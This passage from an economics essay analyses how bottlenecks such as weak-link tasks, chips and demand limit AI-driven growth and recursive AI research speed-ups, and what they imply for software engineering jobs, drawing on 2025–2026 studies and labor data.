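With Φ at 0.95, an extra 1% of output leads to a further 0.95%, which leads to a further 0.90%, and so on, for a total of 20%. Population growth of 1% a year would therefore eventually produce output growth of 20% a year, or 19% per person. Because Φ is so close to 1, the economy would take a very long time to approach that rate. When Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the one before and growth has no limit.

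The slow case is closer to an explosion than growth of 2.5% in 2075 suggests. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that estimates Φ from the yearly automation rate x, which is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

Here 0.5% is the yearly improvement in people's own skills, and 3% is total economic growth. ChatGPT's estimates of past automation put x at 1.7% for private business. The table shows how the result depends on σ with everything else held fixed.

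| σ | Φ at an automation rate of 1.7% | Automation rate at which Φ reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.75% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.25% |

At σ = 0.3, the measured rate is within 0.05 percentage points of the threshold, and a chatbot's reading of economic history is far less precise than that. So even within the model, it is unclear whether the historical pattern eventually explodes.

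That question matters less for this century than it seems to. Even with Φ at about 2, the economy needs some 40 years to automate its weak links, and growth explodes only once the last one is automated. Jones and Tonetti also compare two long-run scenarios. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3% of tasks always need people. With the slow parameter values, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

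### When people stop being the bottleneck

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, which would double output every 2.6 years. In the fastest case in the slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth that year is 13%. The slides use a later run of the model than the March paper.

The disagreement is mostly about dates. Jones and Tonetti's data on automation end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Bayesian Investor takes METR's time horizons as a sign that AI is overtaking people at one cognitive task after another, and thinks the same will happen with physical work. On that view, robots would match a typical worker around the end of this decade, whereas the slow case implies the 2040s or later.

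The step from time horizons to robots is the weakest part of this argument. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, both unlike METR's self-contained tasks. Jones also points to self-driving cars, which are still not finished more than 20 years after DARPA, a US defense agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Even after somebody designs a capable robot, factories have to build millions of them.

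Another of Jones and Tonetti's examples is negotiating a delicate business deal, which is part of distribution for a software company. It needs no robot, so it could be automated much sooner than the wiring. But if customers insist on dealing with a person, it could remain a bottleneck longer than anything else on the list, whatever AI can do.

Jones and Tonetti's model contains only people and machines, so it leaves out limits such as energy. Its projection of infinite income around 2060 is best read as a sign that growth would become very fast until some other shortage stopped it.

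*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) argues that Baumol-type bottlenecks are a weak case against explosive growth, because automating everything else would still bring massive temporary gains. The static formula supports this argument for near-complete automation. If machines became infinitely productive at 90% of the economy by cost and the rest stayed fixed, output would rise tenfold at σ = 0.5 but only 2.7-fold at σ = 0.3. Over 20 years, that would add about 12 percentage points to annual growth in the first case and 5 in the second, and either would be extraordinary. The argument gives little support to a forecast that rests on free software, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. Even if AI can automate nearly everything, Erdil and Besiroglu put explosive growth this century at about as likely as not.

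### What an AI laboratory runs short of

An AI laboratory that finds a better way to train models can use it in its own next training run, and the better model then helps with the research. Distribution doesn't slow this loop because the laboratory doesn't have to persuade outside customers to adopt the improvement, the way the dental company has to persuade clinics.

Researchers measure much of AI progress as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. This measure includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match the predictive accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019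 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 such experiments a month, coding agents that prepare 1,000 will leave 900 waiting. The agents and the final training run also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues add two more possible bottlenecks, which are data and people with the research taste to pick promising ideas. Data may account for more of what is called "algorithmic" progress than the name suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

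The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that a 1.6-times speed-up in a laboratory's engineering speeds up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. The gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. By Amdahl's formula, those figures fit an engineering share of 35–44% of the work. If engineering took no time, AI progress would then speed up by 1.5 to 1.8 times. That is more than the dental company's 1.43, but it is still a one-time gain in speed unless faster progress also speeds up the remaining work.

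### When improvement sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues set out when it would. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labor or chips. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, and they produce more capable AI, which then helps with the search. If 1% better algorithms raise the rate of discovery by a% directly and by b% through more capable AI, the acceleration is self-sustaining when

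a + b > 1.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. If a is 0.5, AI's contribution, b, has to be more than 0.5 for progress to accelerate. b is the product of how much algorithmic improvements raise AI's capabilities and how much those capabilities speed up research. A shortage of chips, data or good judgment reduces that speedup, so b can fall as AI improves, and an acceleration may not last.

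Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with an index compiled by Epoch AI. The acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in research productivity, short of the fourfold gain needed.

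Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on engineers' reports, which may overstate or understate the gain, and the 9% has been rising. According to METR's *Notes*, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's productivity. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short commentary on the Cunningham paper by two of its co-authors, says that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

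### Whether chips can block a software-only speed-up

In a software-only speed-up, AI research accelerates while the stock of chips stays the same. Whether that can happen depends on σ, here between research labor and computing power. If labor accounts for 30% of a laboratory's research costs, the weak-link formula gives the same results as for the dental company. Unlimited AI researchers would make research 1.13 times as fast at σ = 0.25 and 1.43 times as fast at σ = 0.5, and the speed-up would have no limit at σ = 1 or above. The 30% is an illustration, since outsiders don't know how laboratories divide their research budgets.

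In 2025, Benjamin Jones, who coauthored the 2019 automation paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones, applied this reasoning to research. As Cunningham and colleagues describe his argument, if the computing power that runs AI researchers grows much faster than the human workforce, each additional unit of computing power adds less. Charles Jones and Tonetti's rule about unlimited software applies to research as it does to GDP, so the gain depends on the share of research costs that AI takes over.

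Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending and staffing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Labor and computing power are substitutes in their basic model, but strong complements in a version that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to choose between the two versions, so the result depends on whether small experiments are good guides to large models.

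Better algorithms can also get more out of a fixed stock of chips, whereas the dental company's new features don't create more clinic owners. If training becomes 2.5 times as efficient, the same chips can run 2.5 times as many experiments on models of a given ability. This helps most if experiments can stay small. If researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the best one, they can run no more experiments than before.

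A related difficulty is that some methods work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) measures the returns to software research with a ratio r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Once AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then arrives sooner than the last if r is above 1, and later if r is below 1.

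Past estimates of r are too high because they come from years in which laboratories kept buying chips. In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale, the new methods only match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a gain of 2.5 times.

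Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small. On those numbers, however, the growth rate falls by about a quarter, because r compares growth rates and the logarithm of 2.5 is about three-quarters of the logarithm of 3.3. That would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The example is invented, so it can't establish the size of the bias, but even a modest correction could change the forecast if r is close to 1.

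Several models reach a strong conclusion because of an assumption about chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that spending on computing power drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. Its model implies that time horizons would grow more slowly if the growth of computing power slowed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) lets a richer economy pay for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of the work in other research sectors. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would dispute that condition, since their weak links take 40 years to clear even in the fast case. The six years also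 begin only after software research is fully automated, which the argument about chips puts in doubt.

In practice the stock of chips isn't fixed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. They could expand three- to fivefold by taking everyone else's share, though only once and at a very high price. Epoch also found that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Chips used for experiments aren't available to serve the paying customers who fund the next data center.

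Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect only a limited speed-up even if a software intelligence explosion happens. They give a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year. In their model, the result depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how close software already is to the physical limits of efficiency.

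### Whether AI sped up AI research in 2026

The most striking recent evidence comes from pretraining loss. Laboratories first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the loss measures its errors on text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published this figure for OpenAI's models as a step towards safety limits that companies could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

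This timing fits the idea that coding agents have sped up AI research, but other explanations fit too. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training, and that when it solved the problem, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power. If the gains since February are spread over the two stalled years as well, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year. That is still more than twice the earlier slope, but far less than seven times.

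The measure has weaknesses of its own. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. The loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. It barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss, which scored 127 and 149 on a test of overall capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on tasks by rewarding its successes.

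Reinforcement learning may also explain the broader acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were still poor, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If agents had caused a second doubling on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not. A simpler explanation is that the two companies adopted the same technique at different times, though agents may also have contributed at Anthropic.

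The evidence that agents contribute to the work itself is firmer. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But this figure again measures code, and the research that code supports has other inputs.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks to basing a safety limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that such a limit would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. For takeoff forecasts, this means that a stall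 in pretraining wouldn't necessarily stop AI progress, just as it didn't at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

The timing of a takeoff is still very uncertain. Kwa's simple model for METR puts the automation of 99% of AI research around 2032. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation wouldn't guarantee a self-sustaining acceleration, because ideas could still become too hard to find. Politics and regulation could also slow the use of AI that is technically ready. They judge the feedback too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration now but getting stronger, which is a reason to prepare for a takeoff in AI progress without assuming that one has begun.

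### From faster AI to faster growth

Suppose a software-only speed-up produces three years of AI progress in one. Jones and Tonetti's model allows a rough estimate of the economic gain. While capital's share of income is stable, income per person rises by about 1.43% for each 1% of the remaining human tasks that machines take over. If the speed-up tripled the automation rate from 1.7% to 5.1% for that year, income per person would end up about 5% higher than otherwise, equivalent to two and a half years of ordinary growth. This estimate assumes that businesses put the new abilities to use immediately, which they have rarely done with earlier technologies.

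The gain could be smaller because AI may improve mainly at the work its developers do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training methods, from the broad ones the wider economy needs. A computer can easily check whether training code runs faster, so an automated laboratory could improve quickly at writing such code and slowly at judging what a dental clinic would pay for. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point in a review of growth models. Machines that could do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

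A slow economy could still hold back a laboratory making fast progress, because data centers cost money that has to come from revenue or investors. Demand for AI output exceeds supply, so leading laboratories don't yet have trouble finding customers. If their models improved faster than businesses could find uses for them, they would have that trouble, and their money for chips would then depend on distribution.

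Jones warns that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because an economy has to improve nearly every link in the chain to double its output, while an attacker has to break only one. Someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory wouldn't need to wait for robots, better distribution or 40 years of automation.

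## What the bottlenecks imply for forecasts of labor displacement

Bottlenecks limit how much output rises when engineering becomes cheap, but they don't limit job losses in the same way. If each engineer can produce three times as much software but customers want only a little more, companies need far fewer engineers. A forecast of displacement, the loss of jobs or pay when machines take over people's tasks, therefore depends on demand as well as on what AI can do.

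### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Many forecasts start from an exposure index, which estimates how much of each occupation's work AI could speed up. The most widely cited one comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023). It uses a US government database that breaks each occupation into tasks (Lund, Euyang et al., *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). People and a language model judged whether an AI tool could cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality, and an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this standard. By this measure, 80% of US workers have jobs with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half exposed.

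Forecasters have to convert the score, which is about time, into jobs. Suppose a programmer does ten tasks that take equally long, and AI halves the time for six of them. The programmer saves 30% of the working week, so a simple forecast is that companies will employ 30% fewer programmers. This forecast is right only if the savings add up regardless of which tasks they come from and customers want no more software than before.

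Savings from automating individual tasks often don't add up when the tasks are complements. Code that AI writes faster, for example, may just wait longer for a reviewer. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore fare differently, as *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) partly corrects for this by giving each task the score of its least automatable step, so a task whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.1 instead of the average, 0.63. But its index still adds up an occupation's tasks in the usual way.

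When tasks are complements, automating some of them makes the remaining work more valuable, as in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model. An employer may therefore prefer to keep the programmer and sell a better product.

Exposure scores vary with the method used to produce them. Lund and colleagues describe a test in which Yin and colleagues applied the 2023 scoring rules with three newer AI models as judges and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold across the models. Frank and colleagues compared a decade of exposure scores and found that some were negatively correlated, though a combination of five explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations. A systematic review cited in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) found that different methods often lead to contradictory conclusions.

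Even a forecaster who is confident about productivity has to guess how many people will lose their jobs. In August 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would raise productivity by 15% in developed economies and displace 6–7% of US workers. By October 2026, their displacement estimate had risen to 9% with the same assumed productivity gain, and they expected slower hiring to lower employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

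### The demand condition

A simple formula shows how demand enters. Suppose for now that engineering is the only cost of software and that competition passes every saving on to customers. If engineers become A times as productive, the price falls to 1/A of its old level. The price elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, so sales grow by a factor of A^ε. Each engineer now produces A times as much, so the number of engineering jobs changes by the factor

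A^ε / A = A^(ε − 1).

The table works this out for a threefold rise in productivity.

| ε | Software sold, as a multiple | Engineering jobs, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 5.20 | 1.73 |

When A is 3 and ε is 0.5, people buy 73% more software and 42% of engineers lose their jobs. If ε is 1.5 instead, companies need 73% more engineers. The simple exposure forecast matches the top row of the table, where customers buy no extra software. For the programmer who saves 30% of the week, A is 1/0.7, or 1.43. The number of such programming jobs then falls by 30% if ε is 0, falls by 16% if ε is 0.5, and rises by 20% if ε is 1.5.

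### Why distribution and demand hold ε down

Engineering is only about a quarter of a typical software company's costs, so customers never see the price fall by two-thirds. The CES function from the company estimate gives the fall they do see. With the same s and σ, the cost of the finished product falls to

c = [ s·A^(σ − 1) + 1 − s ]^(1/(1 − σ))

of its old level. With s at 0.25, σ at 0.5 and A at 3, c is 0.80, which is a 20% price cut.

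Let η (eta) be the price elasticity of demand for the finished product. Sales then grow by the factor c^(−η). The company also uses more engineering in each unit it sells, by the factor (A·c)^σ, because engineering has become cheaper relative to the product. Multiplying the two and dividing by A gives the change in engineering jobs:

A^(σ − 1) × c^(σ − η).

| η | σ | Software sold | Engineering jobs |
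|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +12% | −42% |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | +35% | −44% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | +40% | −28% |
| 3 | 0.5 | +95% | +1% |

If engineering were the whole cost of software, a price elasticity of demand (η) of 1.5 would increase engineering jobs by 73%. When engineering is a quarter of the cost, the same elasticity leaves companies with 28–44% fewer engineers. If the elasticity of substitution between engineering and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, η would have to be about 3 for the number of jobs to hold steady.

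Business customers are unlikely to respond that strongly to lower prices. A dental clinic needs only one appointment system however little it costs, and the vendor still has to send someone to persuade the owner. Many phone apps are already free to download, so cheaper engineering can't win them users through price. Downloads barely grew while the number of new apps nearly doubled. Demand for internal software may be more elastic, because a bank with a long list of tools it couldn't afford to build can start building them. Engineers who leave software companies might find work on such tools.

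The calculation also holds engineers' pay constant. If they accept lower pay, more of them will keep their jobs, and part of the loss will be in wages rather than jobs.

Across the whole economy, automation can also displace many workers while adding relatively little to output. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating all cognitive work would raise GDP by only 14% at σ = 0.25, yet the people who do that work, and earn half of all labor income, would need other jobs. A low σ is a reason to expect slower change, but not to expect fewer people to lose their old jobs.

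### Who gains

In the third row of the table, the company's revenue rises by 12%, its spending on engineers falls by 28%, and its spending on everything else rises by 25%. If the company could easily find more people who sell well or understand dentists, it would hire them. If such people are scarce, rivals bid for them, and the extra spending goes into their pay or into commissions for an equipment supplier who already visits clinics.

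Job openings show some of this shift towards demand insight. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, reports that in November, openings for product managers, who decide what to build, were at their highest in nearly four years. They had risen by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring across five core technology roles rose from 16% in 2021 to 21%. But hiring of product managers has been flat or falling, so their share rose mostly because hiring in the other roles fell more.

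Within engineering, the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI removes. David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025) treat a job as a bundle of tasks that need different amounts of expertise. As Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, removing the inexpert tasks can raise an occupation's pay while reducing employment, and removing the expert tasks can lower pay. Pay can rise in the first case because the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it. AI may remove a senior engineer's routine coding and leave system design, but for a beginner whose only expertise is turning a specification into code, it removes the work that justified their pay.

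Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, find a similar split within office jobs. They used job histories to estimate each worker's skill at different kinds of task, then simulated automation by language models. Workers who were best at processing information left their occupations and took pay cuts, while colleagues who were better with customers and coordination stayed and earned more. The largest gains went to people who moved in from other occupations after automation removed the task that had kept them out. A nurse who can now build clinic software would be an example. These are simulated effects, but they show why an occupation's exposure score is a poor guide to any one worker's pay.

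Scarcity doesn't guarantee higher pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, argues that employers' bargaining power does more than technology to determine who gets the gains, so a company may keep its savings as profit.

The gains may also be temporary. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do any human job, given enough computing power. It separates bottleneck work, which has to keep expanding for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, such as live theater, which doesn't. As Bara (2025) explains in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labor's share of GDP falls towards zero. If the computing power that replaces an hour of a salesperson's work costs $20, no employer will pay a person much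 more than that, even if the sale is worth $5,000. If wages stayed there while output per worker grew tenfold, labor's share would fall by 90% without any cut in pay.

Bara adds the exception that labor keeps a positive share of GDP if some essential physical work can never be automated. Distribution would have the same effect if clinic owners always insisted on buying from a person.

### Software jobs in late 2026

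The job market for software engineers has partly recovered, mainly for experienced people. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), US software job postings on Indeed rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and June 2026, while all postings fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026.

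| Level | Share of all US postings | Share of software postings, early 2026 | Change in share of tech postings, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 14% | 69.3% | up 9 points |
| Mid-level | 40% | 26.2% | down 7.7 points |
| Entry-level | 46% | 4.5% | down just over 1 point |

Entry-level jobs were already a small part of tech postings in 2019, and senior roles gained share mostly from mid-level ones.

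Other figures suggest weaker demand for software engineers. Rachitsky reports that engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies grew by 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the latest year. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the 12 months to April 2026, less than half the 239,000 they hired in 2022. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hiring has fallen by 17%. Postings therefore overstate demand, perhaps because companies are struggling to find the senior engineers they want or because they are advertising jobs they don't intend to fill.

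Pay has changed much less than hiring. In payroll records, average pay rose somewhat more for developers aged 22–25 than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference has since narrowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that companies had cut back on their lowest-paid hires, which raises the average without raising anybody's pay. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of many engineers' income.

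### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from those payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms that use ADP for payroll, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, so there is no sign of mass displacement.

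Employment of young people fell because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations.

Critics have other explanations for the fall in young workers' employment. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, after allowing for different causes.

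| Allowing for | Relative fall in employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

The interest-rate test may miss the effect on office jobs, because its measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. The timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening after rates started to fall.

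Education is harder to dismiss, because adjusting for it halves the estimate. This could mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the formal knowledge people learn at college, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

The pandemic accounts for some of the fall since 2020. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss had reversed that gain by late 2022, and the remaining 17 came later.

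A bigger concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, and the margin of error on the smaller figure includes zero. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar falls in hiring in the US and the UK. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly well established, but its size and AI's part in it are not.

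### Counting layoffs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, notes that the count includes only announced layoffs. It misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, which is how most of the change in the ADP data happened. Goldman's model estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The count could also include some layoffs that AI didn't cause, since a company that is losing money may prefer to blame AI.

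Announced AI layoffs fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The decline may not last, because companies have historically automated routine jobs mostly in recessions. Goldman found that employment in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

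Workers aged 35 and over have suffered most from AI layoffs and take about five weeks longer to find a new job, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Experience seems to protect people while they stay with an employer, but not once they have to look for a new one.

Construction jobs linked to data centers are 319,000 above their normal trend. This figure isn't a count of new jobs to set against the layoffs, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The increase fits the idea that money moves to whatever is scarce, since AI companies are short of computing power and electricians and builders gain as a result.

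### What could undo the reassurance

Companies still need people to decide what to build, check it and sell it, so engineers who lose coding work could move to those tasks unless AI does them too. There are early signs that it might. Goldman sees weaker employment in marketing and customer service, which are part of distribution, as well as in some technology jobs.

Cheaper distribution would help engineers at first. If AI made every input at a software company three times as productive, the price would fall by two-thirds, and at η = 1.5 the company would need 73% more engineers instead of 28% fewer. Sales would have to grow fivefold, which is impossible in a market of 3,000 clinics, though conceivable for a new kind of product. But the formula applies only while people still do part of the work. Once AI can sell and specify products without people, engineers have no other tasks at the company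 to move into.

The loss of junior jobs could do harm even if senior work remains human. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a career in which people can do senior work only after doing junior work. If junior work pays $40,000 a year and senior work $60,000, a machine that does junior work 10% more cheaply lowers junior pay to $36,000. Senior pay rises to about $64,400, because cheaper junior work makes each senior more productive. Someone starting out loses $4,000 a year now and gains $4,400 a year two decades later. At an interest rate of 3.5%, the later gain is worth half as much today, so fewer people choose the career. When the savings from automation are small, the resulting shortage of experienced workers lowers the economy's long-run output.

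In this example, the career would regain its earlier value only if automation cut the cost of junior work by more than half, which near-free engineering would easily do. But in the model, juniors can always find work at the machine's price and borrow against their future pay. Few graduates could live on what a coding agent costs to run, and the ADP data suggest that companies respond to automation by not hiring them. The closest historical evidence comes from industrial robots. In US industries where robots took over mainly junior tasks, employment fell further, the average employee got older, and the pay gap between young and old widened.

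Cutting junior hiring would take years to cause a shortage of senior engineers. If people need five years to become senior and then work for another 30, and companies halve their junior hiring today, the number of senior engineers would be unchanged after five years, 8% lower after ten and 25% lower after twenty. Unless AI can do senior work by then, companies will be short of people to specify and check what it builds. A single company has little reason to prevent this, because the juniors it trains can leave for a rival.
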